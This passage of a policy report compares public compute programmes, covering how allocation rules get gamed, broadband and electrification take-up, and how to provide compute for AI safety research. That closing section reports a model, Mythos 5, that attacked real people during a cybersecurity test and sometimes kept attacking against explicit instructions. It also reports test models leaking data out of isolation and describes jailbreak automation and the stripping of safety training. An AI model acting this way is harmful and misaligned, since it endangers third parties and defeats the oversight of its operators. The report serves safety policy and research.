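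Such duties suit start-ups less well, because investors expect them to keep something to sell. Sovereign AI has instead asked some of its compute recipients for an investment option. Computer Weekly describes this as a right of first refusal, which normally lets the holder match another investor's offer. Taxpayers could then share in a company's success, but only if the government has cash to invest at that point. The option does not give the public access to what the company builds.

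UKRI also reserves the right to pause access for urgent national needs. It promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A two-month interruption may still prevent a doctoral student near the end of a grant from finishing, though a company could perhaps survive it. The programme could extend the project by the weeks lost and automatically restore its computing hours.

An especially useful rule would require users to state in each paper how many GPU-hours the whole project used, including failed runs. Few papers report this now. The rule would be easy to follow, because the operator already has the figures and could send them to the user when an allocation ends.

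### How people get round the rules

Any rule that decides who gets something valuable gives people a reason to work around it. Most ways of doing so leave traces in records that a programme already keeps.

| Rule | How someone could exploit it | What would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Only small firms qualify | A large company uses a small one as a front | Most jobs come from people outside the named firm |
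| Applicants score one another | Friends in different pools trade high scores | Certain pairs score each other well above what other reviewers give |
| Lottery among good proposals | A laboratory enters several versions under different names | Near-identical text and more entries per department |
| First come, first served up to 50,000 hours | A firm splits a large project into pieces | The same team returns with the same model |
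| Firms cover part of the cost | A firm overstates its staff time | Declared costs land exactly on the required minimum |
| Priority for certain subjects or groups | Applicants relabel ordinary work | Descriptions change after a new priority list, but the code doesn't |
| Awards based on stated need | Applicants ask for twice what they need | Much of the award goes unused, or a rush of jobs comes at the end |
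| Duty to publish results | A firm publishes something trivial | The paper accounts for a tiny share of the hours used |

A laboratory can greatly improve its odds in a lottery by entering several versions of a proposal. If each proposal in the middle tier has a 30 per cent chance, a laboratory that gets four versions into the draw has a 76 per cent chance of winning at least once. On the Innovator route, UKRI allowed each person to lead only one application but set no limit per organisation. Limiting each laboratory to one entry would be fairer in a lottery, although the funder would have to decide what counts as a laboratory.

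Some rules meant to prevent gaming can themselves be gamed. On the Innovator route, a project that had not already used a smaller award got its full hours only after a trial month. UKRI's example of a test for passing the trial was whether the project had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This helps identify people who asked for a machine they could not use, but it also rewards running pointless jobs. Signs of such gaming would be a burst of use that stops soon after 10,000 hours, on chips that were reserved but did little calculation. A better test would be whether the code runs efficiently on more GPUs than before.

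These patterns are reasons to ask questions, but they don't prove cheating. If many firms request exactly 50,000 hours, they may have trimmed their plans to fit the limit, which is harmless. A late rush of jobs may follow a broken dataset or a conference deadline. Comparing the same route before and after a rule change is more informative than looking at a single year.

*Resource Allocation Reductions*, from the American energy laboratory NLR, describes an automatic remedy for unused hours. After each of the first three quarters, the laboratory compares each project's use with its plan and reduces the allocations of projects that have fallen behind. Other projects can then use the time, but users who expect a cut have a reason to use up hours just before the quarter ends. Australia's research cloud takes a gentler approach by setting time limits and encouraging users to return resources and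 reapply when they need them (Nectar, 2021). A compute programme could go further and guarantee that anyone who returns hours a month early gets the same number back later in the year.

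## Getting the intended users to use it

When an operator reassigns a project's unused hours, the machine stays busy, but the hours may move from newcomers to groups that already know how to use a supercomputer. This would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only how busy the machine was. Electricity and broadband programmes had a similar problem because their headline figures mostly measured what they had built.

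### India's electrified villages

By 28 April 2018, every inhabited village in India officially had electricity. The power minister told Parliament that a village counted as electrified if it had a transformer and lines, power in public places such as schools and health centres, and connections in at least 10 per cent of its homes. A village of 200 households could therefore count with only 20 of them connected. According to another answer to Parliament, the definition set no minimum power supply, so those 20 might have had power for only a few hours a day.

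India had 18,452 villages without electricity in April 2015. States dealt with 13,123 of them in two years and the rest in another 13 months. But when The Hindu asked about households, a senior official said that on average about 83 per cent of rural households had electricity, with some states at 100 per cent and one at only 47. "Obviously this does not complete the objective of electrification, we know it," he said.

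The actual gap was much smaller than the definition allowed, and counting villages made some sense while many had no line at all. The ministry also argued, in Millennium Post's *Centre clarifies on electrification of 'all villages'*, that the debate had "lost significance" because the Saubhagya scheme already aimed to connect every household. The scheme went on to connect about 28 million. But counting connected households can also mislead. In Kenya, newly connected homes used very little power.

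### Take-up in Australia and Britain

Broadband companies count the premises their network passes, meaning those that could order a service. Take-up is the share of these that do. In June 2025 Australia's NBN had 8.63 million connected premises (NBN Co, 2025) out of about 12.6 million that were ready to connect, a take-up of 69 per cent more than a decade after construction began.

Not all of the other 31 per cent of premises are failures of the programme, since some are empty and the occupants of others use a rival network or rely on their phones. But the number of connected premises has almost stopped rising. NBN Co's *Half-Year Report 2026* (2026) shows an increase of only about 28,000 in 2025, although the company made 66,000 more premises ready to connect in the second half of that year.

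Take-up of the fibre upgrades is much lower. By the end of 2025 NBN Co had made about 5 million premises on copper lines eligible for full fibre, and just over a million had switched. Many of the 5 million had become eligible only recently. Some customers also had to order a plan of at least 500 megabits per second to get the upgrade, a condition NBN Co decided to relax from July 2026.

In Britain, people signed up for subsidised broadband faster than planners expected. The superfast broadband programme of the 2010s paid companies, mostly BT, to upgrade areas where they would otherwise have lost money. The subsidy covered the gap between the construction cost and the company's expected income, so a low forecast of take-up meant a larger subsidy. Suppose it costs £1,000 to bring fibre past a home, and each customer eventually brings in £1,500 of profit before construction costs. At 20 per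 cent take-up, the company earns £300 per home and needs a £700 subsidy. At 60 per cent, it earns £900 and needs only £100.

BT's contracts assumed take-up of about 20 per cent and required BT to return part of the extra profit if take-up exceeded that. In August 2015, with take-up near 30 per cent, BT set aside £129 million to return. By the end of 2016 the expected sum had grown to £292 million, which local authorities could spend on reaching more homes. Take-up in the subsidised areas was roughly 60 per cent by 2020.

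A government that subsidises a private computing cluster could use a similar clause. If the operator sold more time to commercial customers than it had forecast, it would owe the public additional GPU-hours, so it would gain less from submitting a pessimistic forecast with its bid. The clause should let the operator keep part of the extra income, because otherwise it would have little reason to look for more customers. The clause would not help if nobody used the public share.

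### The Affordable Connectivity Program

The United States tried to raise broadband take-up by paying part of low-income households' internet bills. The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) began at the end of 2021 with $14.2 billion. It took up to $30 a month off a household's bill, or $75 on tribal land, and offered up to $100 towards a laptop or tablet. Enrolment peaked at about 23 million households, less than half of those eligible.

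How many of the 23 million were newly connected is disputed. In an FCC survey of enrolled households, 68 per cent said they had previously had inconsistent service or none. A narrower group, 47 per cent, had had no connection or only a mobile one. Republican senators who opposed more funding argued that most of the money had gone to households that already paid for broadband.

The programme's cost per new connection depends heavily on how many of the households it subsidised were new to home internet. A $30 monthly discount costs $360 a year per household. The government therefore paid about $770 a year for each new connection if 47 per cent of households were new to home internet, and $1,800 if only 20 per cent were. The money spent on households that already had internet still helped poor families with a bill, but a cash payment could have done that too.

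Congress did not renew funding for the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP). The FCC stopped accepting new households in February 2024, paid the full discount for the last time in April and closed the programme on 1 June. Charter had the most ACP customers of any provider, about 5 million. Over the next two quarters its total number of internet customers fell by 259,000, and it blamed most of the loss on the end of the programme. If all 259,000 had been ACP customers, they would have made up about 5 per cent of its ACP base.

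So most households seem to have kept their service, at least at first. This supports the view that many would have paid anyway, although Charter also offered cheaper plans to keep them, and some may have cut back on other things to pay the bill. The survey and the cancellations measure different things, since a household new to the internet could find it useful and then decide to pay for it, which would be a success for a temporary subsidy.

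Compute programmes could learn the same thing more cheaply by asking applicants, before the award, how much computing they used in the past year and what they will do if they are turned down. A group that spent $50,000 on cloud computing last year and now gets the same hours free has saved $50,000 but has no more computing than before. Programmes would need to check the answers against invoices, since applicants would soon learn which answers help them.

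### Price, equipment, skills and doubt about the future

Price is the best-documented obstacle, thanks to studies like the Kenyan experiment, but others remain once it is removed. Revati Prasad, head of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, told Fierce Network that people also need devices and the skills to use digital tools, and that the digital divide is "not a one-time thing" that a programme can close for good.

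For a research group, the equivalent of a device is usually data in a usable form, somewhere to store it, and a person with time to run the experiments. Scotty Strachan, who works on the network that connects Nevada's public colleges, raised this at a March 2026 workshop on regional centres for NAIRR. He wanted to know where the data were before discussing AI. His slides are in *Envisioning NAIRR State and Regional Hubs* (2026), from CASC, an association of American research-computing centres.

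Strachan's main point was about skills. Nevada's institutions have had access to advanced computing for decades, yet he sees "no culture of use/practice" there. He blames administrators who buy impressive equipment but don't hire the professionals to support it, which leaves small teams with high turnover. He has an obvious interest in more support staff, but a shortage of machines doesn't easily explain why use stayed low while machines were available.

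The University of Memphis found something similar when it opened iTiger, a regional GPU cluster, in 2024. At leading research universities, students learn to use a cluster through courses and their supervisors' projects. According to *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025), institutions in the Memphis region had offered little of that exposure. A new user there may have no colleague nearby to ask for help.

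People also hesitate to rely on something that may disappear. A lecturer who rebuilds a course around a public machine wastes months of work if the account closes the next year. Allen and Taufer point out that the current award for ACCESS, the American programme that shares out time on national research computers, runs out in 2027. In CASC's survey of 103 people involved in research computing, respondents named unstable or insufficient funding as an obstacle more often than any other, at 48 per cent of answers. Evidence that this doubt by itself lowers take-up is more limited than the evidence about price, because few studies have tried to separate the two.

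An end date announced well in advance does less harm than a sudden one. Australia's School Student Broadband Initiative gave free home internet to about 30,000 families. It closed to new families in June 2025 but will serve existing ones until June 2028. That gives them three years to plan, whereas households in the US Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) had a few months.

### What NAIRR's numbers cover

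NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students as users of the American NAIRR pilot. By September 2026 NSF was counting over 800 research projects, and Bruch gives a figure of 900 that includes both research teams and educators. Because these figures count different things, the rise from 600 to 900 is partly growth and partly the addition of educators.

NSF concluded in September that the pilot had demonstrated demand for national AI infrastructure. But its announcement doesn't say how many hours applicants requested or how many applicants it turned down, and none of the three accounts says how many GPU-hours people used.

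Nagar and Eaves calculated a pool of about 5,000 H100 chips, which allows a rough estimate of the supply per award. If the 900 awards each lasted a year and were spread evenly over two and a half years, about 360 would have been active at any time, with an average of 14 chips each. That is about 120,000 GPU-hours per award over the year, 12 times what Britain offers newcomers. Either the typical award is generous, a few large projects take most of the pool, or much of it goes unused. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell which is right from the number of teams alone.

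NSF also stresses that the teams come from all 50 states, which is a weak test of how widely access has spread. One team in each state would meet it, even if the other 850 were at a dozen rich universities. A better measure would be the number of institutions using a national machine for the first time, and how many hours they used.

### Who uses America's older research computers

ACCESS, which is older and larger than NAIRR, keeps much better records. ACCESS reports on its website that it has served 2,082 research institutions and given allocations to 58,952 users. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) covers usage from September 2022 to December 2023. In those 16 months, only about 11,500 people ran jobs directly on the main machines, and about a tenth of them used roughly 90 per cent of the computing. Most of the 11,500 ran fewer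 than 50 jobs each, or about three a month.

Some of this concentration is normal, because a climate model needs far more computing than a homework exercise and one person often submits jobs for a whole team. When White and colleagues grouped jobs by the professor in charge, the top tenth of these groups had a little under 80 per cent. But the records don't show whether someone who ran ten jobs and stopped had finished the work or given up.

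Even among people with accounts, use of computing differs widely between institutions. Over the ten years to 2023, larger master's-level colleges, which teach many students but do less research, had about 5 per cent of the users but used only about 1 per cent of the computing.

User numbers also rose steadily over the decade, while the number of professors with active projects stayed flat. Existing research groups were adding students, but few new groups were joining. A programme could therefore report record user numbers every year without reaching any new laboratories. ACCESS now reports twice as many projects and lead researchers as its predecessor, XSEDE, which suggests that its simpler application process has helped.

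Three times as many people used the computers through science gateways as ran jobs on them directly. A gateway is a website where a biologist, for example, can submit a protein sequence and get back a predicted structure without logging in to the supercomputer. During the same 16 months, gateways served 35,185 users with 3 per cent of the computing. The average direct user consumed about 100 times as much computing as the average gateway user. The count of gateway users may be too low, because some gateways don't report theirs, or too high, because anyone who uses two gateways is counted twice.

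### Europe's AI Factories and India's marketplace

The available figures for Europe and India mostly describe supply. In February 2026 EuroHPC JU counted 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas", which offer free, customised support to small firms and start-ups. The announcement doesn't give the number of firms served or hours used, so it is evidence that help is widely available in Europe, but not that small firms are using it.

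EuroHPC's operators could easily fill this gap, because their supercomputers log the owner and length of every job. They could report how many small firms applied, were granted computing time, ran a job and came back for more. It would also help to know how many of these firms were based in countries without an AI factory of their own.

By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission had contracted more than 38,000 GPUs from private suppliers and advertised an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly $0.75) per GPU-hour. That is very cheap by international standards, but 10,000 hours still cost ₹650,000, more than 17 months of a standard government stipend for a doctoral student. A student could afford short experiments at that price but would need a grant for a project of the size that British newcomers can run for free.

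Neither number measures how many hours people used. The marketplace's 38,000 chips could in principle supply 333 million GPU-hours a year, but a supplier's contract may only fix the price of chips it will provide if someone orders them. India also made some very large awards. In 2025 it granted one company, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100 chips for six months to build an Indian language model, which is about 18 million GPU-hours, or the equivalent of 1,800 grants of 10,000 hours each. The award may be a good use of the money, but including it in a national total would make students' access look much better than it is.

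### Four ways to count a GPU-hour

A programme needs at least four figures to know whether it is reaching the people it was meant for:

- hours offered, which is what the machine could supply while it is working
- hours allocated, which is what the programme has promised to projects
- hours used, which is what those projects ran
- hours used by first-time institutions, or whichever group the programme wants to reach

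Suppose a machine offers 10 million GPU-hours a year and is intended partly to bring in institutions that have never had an allocation.

| | First-time institutions | Experienced institutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours allocated | 2.0 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 million |
| Hours used | 0.9 million | 5.1 million | 6.0 million |
| Share of own allocation used | 45% | 73% | 67% |
| Share of all hours used | 15% | 85% | 100% |

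First-time institutions account for only 15 per cent of the hours used and 9 per cent of the hours offered, although the minister can truthfully announce that researchers have been awarded 90 per cent of the machine's time.

Suppose the operator takes back the 1.1 million hours that newcomers left unused and gives them to experienced groups, which use them all. Total use rises from 60 to 71 per cent of the hours offered, while the newcomers' share of use falls to 13 per cent. The extra research is a gain, but if the operator does this every year without finding out why newcomers fell behind, the programme will gradually become one for experienced users.

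The figures also help to locate the cause. If newcomers receive few hours, the problem is probably the application process or who hears about it. In this example they received 22 per cent of the allocated hours but used less than half of their share, which suggests they lacked help, data or staff time. If newcomers use their whole allocation but finish little, an engineer should look at their code.

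The programme should define "first-time" institutions strictly, for example as those that have used no more than 1,000 GPU-hours in the past five years. That would exclude a famous university where one more department has opened an account, but include a college that ran a single job ten years ago and is probably still a newcomer. The programme should also check whether each year's newcomers are still running jobs two years later, because that is the best sign that the help worked.

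Hours used can also include time when chips sit idle. A job may hold a GPU for a day while it waits for data or for a person to type the next command. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared American system with more than 1,400 GPUs and average utilisation of only 21 per cent. After the operators introduced reservations for one sought-after type of chip, the average rose to 31 per cent. That is equivalent to about 140 more chips running all year, at almost no hardware cost.

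Low utilisation does not prove that researchers have enough chips. *Sharing GPUs and Programmable Switches in a Federated Testbed with SHARY* (2025) points out that research tends to come in bursts. A group may need eight GPUs for two days and then spend a week studying the results, so a machine can have a long queue on Tuesday and be half empty on Sunday.

Operators can fill idle time with low-priority jobs that stop as soon as someone else needs the machine. The National Research Platform does this for a network of scientific projects, which received 6.5 million hours on ordinary processors in 2024. This is sensible, but operators should report these jobs separately. Otherwise, an operator could raise utilisation to 90 per cent even if the intended users weren't using the machine.

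### What it costs to help people

Even successful applicants have to wait before they can use NAIRR. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) told researchers at the University of Utah to expect a decision within three months and setup to take another one to three weeks. A lecturer whose course starts in late August would need to apply by early May to be safe. NAIRR answers support requests through its website and holds office hours once a month.

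Utah's researchers also have help on campus from a computing centre with 45 staff, students and interns for just over 2,000 users. Atkins and colleagues encourage people to start on local machines before moving to national ones. That is good advice in Utah, but a small college may have no local machines and nobody to ask for help.

National budgets for support are small compared with the cost of chips. The programmes in the table below do different jobs, so the table shows only the rough size of the spending.

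| Programme | What the money covers | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| XSEDE, 2014–2021 | Operations and user support for national research computers | over $20 million |
| ACCESS | Coordination, allocation and user support for the same kind of computers | $10.4 million |
| NAIRR operations centre | Portal, coordination, training and support | $7 million |

The XSEDE figure comes from *Use of accounting concepts to study research*. The ACCESS figure comes from a five-year budget of $52 million, which is divided among five lead institutions and their partners. If NAIRR's centre spent its whole budget on the 900 teams, each would get about $7,800 a year, enough for 11 or 12 working days from an experienced specialist who costs $150,000 a year. Teams would get less than that in practice, because the centre also has to build the portal and coordinate the suppliers.

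Spending more on support engineers could pay for itself quickly. If each of the 1,000 British newcomers from the earlier mix of grants received 10,000 GPU-hours and two days of an engineer's time, the GPU-hours would cost about £15.7 million, at £1.57 each. The nine engineers needed would cost £810,000 a year, at £90,000 each including overheads. They would cover their cost if they prevented just over 5 per cent of those hours from going unused or being spent on badly written code. Given how much faster well-tuned training can be, that seems easy to achieve on a group's first project, though it would be harder with people who already know the machine.

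Software can help people whom no programme could afford to help individually. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster for computing in subjects such as history and literature, with a service built around what users asked for: a model at a web address, a notebook (a page for writing and running code) with a GPU already attached, and a quota they can read on a dashboard. A historian who wants to transcribe 10,000 letters has no reason to learn how a supercomputer schedules jobs.

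ACCESS's experience suggests that gateways could reach many people using little computing power. A public programme could run several open-weight models on a small part of its machine and let any researcher with a university login use them the same day. A gateway would be much less useful to someone who wants to train a model or change how one works, so it should not replace ordinary accounts. It might also lead some users to apply for their own computing hours, and the programme could track how many do.

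Training courses are cheaper than engineers but probably less effective for somebody with a specific problem. Local helpers fall between the two. By 2021 XSEDE had more than 700 Campus Champions at over 300 American institutions, according to *Strategies for Democratization of Supercomputing* (2021). They helped colleagues on their campus use national machines and asked one another for advice. The scheme cost XSEDE little because most champions did this as part of another job, but colleges with overstretched staff were less able to provide one.

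A programme could pay for those posts where they are missing. Paying $60,000, half a specialist's salary, at each of 50 small colleges would cost $3 million a year. That is a large share of the NAIRR centre's annual $7 million, but less than 2 per cent of the $170 million it would cost to rent the pilot's chips. NSF could draw the money from the $100 million it announced in August 2026 for state and regional AI hubs, which will combine computing with training.

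The hubs may be tempted to spend most of their money on chips, which are easier to show to visitors. CASC (2026) reports that speakers from federal agencies and universities at a March 2026 meeting repeatedly said human capital was as important as hardware, and that people from community and tribal colleges described their own needs. NSF could release part of each hub's hardware money only after the hub has hired its support staff and ten institutions new to national computing have each run a real project on rented machines. A hub that couldn't find ten such institutions would then find out before spending that money on chips.

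## Providing for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to understand, test and prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems. Safety researchers need GPU-hours and engineers, as other users of public compute do, but some also need access to models that companies haven't released, or a test environment where an AI agent's harmful behaviour can't hurt anyone. A public machine can easily meet only some of these needs, and can barely meet others, so a government should work out which ones it can meet before reserving any capacity.

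### What safety researchers need besides GPU-hours

To find out why a model gave an answer, a researcher needs access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its internal states (the numbers it computes between question and answer). The researcher can then test what caused the answer by changing some of those numbers and checking whether the answer changes.

Other researchers train small models to deceive, then test ways to detect the deception. These researchers need permission to create such models and control over who can copy them. Companies' terms can hinder this work. Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and that such restrictions can limit independent testing.

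Safety tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can run for days. The chips may be idle for much of that time while the agent waits for another program to respond. An operator that cuts the allocations of projects with low utilisation would therefore cut the allocation of a project running such a test.

| Kind of work | Needs besides GPU-hours | Can a public machine serve it? |
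|---|---|---|
| Studying open-weight models | Internal states, large models already loaded | Yes |
| Retraining small models to show bad behaviour | Permission, control over copies, engineers | Yes, and this work needs the most GPU-hours |
| Testing agents | Isolation, monitoring, long runs, often a company's model | Partly |
| Studying unreleased frontier models | The company's consent and help | Rarely, because the model usually stays on the company's machines |

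The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed most of the items in the last two rows when it investigated an incident of July 2026. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the researchers took a summary of the model's work up to that point, added evidence that the target was a real person, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, although by then it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

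The researchers used the original records and the model's full written reasoning, and ran the model with its cybersecurity filters off. A university with 5,000 GPUs but no agreement with Anthropic could not have done the experiment.

### What exists now

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NSF funds and Northeastern University develops, serves people who study open-weight models. The largest of these models are too big for most academic hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, while four A100 chips hold at most 320 gigabytes. NDIF loads one copy of a model and lets many people share it.

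With the software described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), a researcher uses a laptop to write a program that specifies which of the model's internal states to read or change. The software sends these instructions to the server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns the results. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may take only a fraction of a second. Ordinary supercomputers handle such tasks badly, because each user normally reserves whole chips and loads a separate copy of the model.

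NDIF is small, with eight H200 chips and 24 older A40s, according to its *Cracking open AI's black box*. The H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for Llama 405B or the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but not both at full size. NDIF credits itself and its software with more than 110 published papers, but anyone can run the software on their own hardware, so the 32 chips probably account for only some of those papers. NDIF also counts 1,200 members in its online forum, though they may not all run experiments. Researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the service for free. NSF plans to give NDIF time on DeltaAI, a larger cluster in Illinois.

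The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a cluster of 256 A100s with its own support team. Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* lists about 50 papers and projects that used it. One paper showed how to automate attacks that bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models, and another presented a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions. That is a lot of research for a machine with about the raw speed of 80 Isambard-AI chips, or 1.5 per cent of the British machine. But by September 2025 the centre was accepting new outside users only if they had a safety grant from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and its general application form, Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed.

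In Britain, AISI gives outside researchers some of its share of Isambard-AI. Workshop slides from STFC (2024), a British research council, list AISI's share beside the research councils' schemes and the shares of the machine's hosts, but don't give its size. Geodesic Research, which relies on philanthropic money, used some of AISI's computing time to study midtraining, a stage between a model's first training and its final tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) says in its acknowledgements that AISI's grant of access made the work possible, and thanks the Bristol staff for help with troubleshooting. OpenAI and Anthropic gave credits for using their models over the internet.

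AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 it awarded grants to 60 projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund totals £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. When the fund launched, the UK government also offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At the median H100 price of $3.92 an hour, the full £5 million would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 28,000 per project if split equally.

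The fund's future is less certain. In February AISI said applications for the next round would open in the summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who spent the spring preparing for the summer round may have wasted that time.

### Whether society gets too little safety research

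The argument for reserving part of a public machine for safety research has three premises: society gets too little of this research, a shortage of compute is one of the causes, and a reservation would get the compute to the right people. If any of these is false, the money would do more good elsewhere.

Advocates often support the first premise by comparing budgets, but this is weak evidence. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the largest philanthropic funder's spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in 2024, a tiny sum beside what technology companies spend on computing clusters. Car makers also spend far more on factories than on crash tests, and that ratio alone doesn't show whether they run enough crash tests.

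Good proposals that go unfunded are better evidence of need than the total number of applications. The Alignment Project received 800 applications, but people will take free support even when they have little need for it, just as nearly every Kenyan household accepted a free electricity connection. AISI shortlisted 101 of the applications after checking their feasibility and the teams' ability, and 41 of those got no money. Funding those 41 at the average grant would have cost another £18 million, though some presumably proved weak on closer reading.

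A sceptic can reply that companies already pay for safety research, because customers don't want unreliable products, and that some governments now spend heavily on it too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million. But AISI's American counterpart will get about $10 million this year.

Companies have good reasons to fund work that makes a product reliable, but much weaker reasons to fund work that might delay a release or embarrass them. The Star's article notes that outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in company safeguards. The first premise therefore seems strongest for independent checks and for basic methods that any company could copy, so a reservation ought to favour those.

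### How far compute limits the work

The second premise is weaker. Geodesic's acknowledgement is direct evidence that compute made a project possible, but it is only one case, and people who receive gifts tend to be generous in their thanks.

Much safety research needs few chips. Papers on large models at leading conferences used a median of four GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of these papers focused on a model's first stage of training, the only kind of work that used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The Center for AI Safety's list includes a project that removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The Alignment Project also funds economists and mathematicians, some of whom may need no GPUs.

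Skilled staff may be a tighter limit than compute. The £90,000 a year that a specialist costs would buy about 57,000 hours on Isambard-AI at £1.57 each. A group with nobody who can run a training job would benefit more from the specialist, while a group with three such people and a long queue would prefer the hours. A funder that offers only one will not give some groups what they most need.

For other questions, the obstacle is access to a particular model. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that the company's Claude models could sometimes detect changes that a researcher made to their internal states. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports an attempt to repeat this on an open-weight model, which had no successes in 400 trials. The paper tentatively attributes the ability to Anthropic's particular training, at the scale of its largest models. More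 chips would not settle this, because only Anthropic can run the test on Claude or let others run it.

Compute limits some safety projects more than others. Median GPU use partly reflects what researchers could get, and a project that retrains a model 200 times with small changes can't start without a large allocation. Lack of compute holds back retraining studies, partly holds back work on the largest open-weight models, and is mostly not what holds back work on unreleased models. This supports reserving a small amount of compute for safety research while also funding other kinds of support.

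### Relabelled projects and faster capabilities

The third premise, that a reservation would reach safety researchers who now miss out, gets some support from Britain's recent rules. The *AI open access call* named six priority areas, including fusion energy, materials and medical research, and AI safety was not among them. A safety project could apply under the heading of novel algorithms, but other applicants, many of whom would work in other fields, would score its fit with the priorities.

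Safety researchers can get compute through ordinary application routes where the scope is wider. NSF's review of NAIRR's first two years features a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used the programme, without needing a safety quota, to study whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Widening the scope of the general call might therefore achieve part of what a reservation would, without reducing other users' access.

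Once a programme reserves compute hours for safety research, people will describe other work as safety research to get them. The boundary is vague even when everyone is honest. The Center for AI Safety's list includes a new method for detecting malicious Android apps, which makes phones safer but has little to do with whether AI systems behave safely. Reviewers could ask applicants to name the harmful behaviour they are studying and the result that would show their method had failed. Somebody who has only changed the title of a proposal will find the second question hard to answer. But the reservation has worked if the extra hours persuade a good vision researcher to take up a real safety problem.

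A more serious objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a more predictable way to train models. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training. A small experiment like this could matter a lot, because a faster method is worth most to the companies with the most chips. The objection therefore applies even though 5 per cent of Isambard-AI is only about 270 GPUs.

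The better answer is that a safety reservation probably slows capabilities slightly if it takes compute hours from start-ups building frontier AI models. Sovereign AI lists these models first among the things its start-up applicants are building. This answer fails if the government buys extra chips for the reservation. Reviewers would then have to weigh each project's likely help to safety against its help to everyone training larger models.

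### A quota, a bonus or a separate machine

If Britain gave safety research about 5 per cent of Isambard-AI (1.9 million GPU-hours a year), that would cover either one grant of the largest size and 50 newcomers, or about 300 training runs of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | Researchers know the hours will be there next year | Hours sit idle when there are few good proposals |
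| Priority score | No idle hours, and weak proposals still lose | The number of hours varies, and everyone has a reason to claim the label |
| Separate facility | It can have its own isolation, loaded models and specialist staff | It is expensive, and small machines are harder to keep busy |

A fixed quota for safety research is easy to run. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* shows 132 of that cluster's 152 computers assigned to NSF and NAIRR. Britain's start-ups alone have asked for more time than Isambard-AI supplies in a year, so without a quota, safety projects could lose their access if ministers' priorities changed. The operator can give general users any reserved hours still unclaimed by the middle of each quarter.

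A priority score adds points to safety proposals in the general competition. With five reviewers as imprecise as those in the earlier example, even a bonus of half a star would let a safety proposal beat an equally good rival about four times in five. That would be close to a quota, but nobody would know in advance how many hours safety research would get. A priority score also wouldn't help a researcher who needs isolation or an engineer's support.

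A separate cluster of 256 current chips would cost about $20 million to buy and install, at the $80,000 per chip used earlier, and $1.2 million a year to run. With four specialists at $150,000 a year each, the total over five years is about $29 million. This is less than the Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $36 million), but the cluster would have only a twentieth as many chips as Isambard-AI.

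Retraining projects suit a quota, since they need many hours but little special equipment. Agent tests justify a separate facility, because isolation is hard to add to a machine that hundreds of other people use. That facility could perhaps have 30 or 40 chips instead of 256. Researchers who study open-weight models can share a service like NDIF with linguists and psychologists, and a programme can provide it without deciding whose work counts as safety research.

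### Vetting users and keeping models secure

Strict vetting of everyone would shut out the newcomers a public programme is meant to attract, so the checks should depend on the work. Someone studying an open-weight model can already download it at home, so an ordinary university login is enough. A team that trains a deceptive model could be required to get a second person's approval before copying it off the machine. British applicants already go through some checks, because UKRI applies its "trusted research" policy on the risks of international collaboration to AIRR projects.

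Access to unreleased models and records of dangerous behaviour should be limited to named individuals. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side see the complete records and gave a larger group redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Tiered access is slower than giving everyone the same files, but it lets more people check the work without spreading the riskiest details.

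The isolation of AI models during testing failed in two different ways in the summer of 2026. UK AISI had deliberately given its models internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. It learned of the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. At Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, the models were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. A rule against internet access would have prevented the first failure but not the second. Preventing the second kind requires someone other than the team running the test to check the connection continually.

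A shared supercomputer is a poor place for such tests. Isambard-AI's firewall, metering and user-specific permissions suit ordinary research, but its users also need fast links to the outside world. Agents could instead run on separate hardware with no outside connection, using a simulated internet. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this sort.

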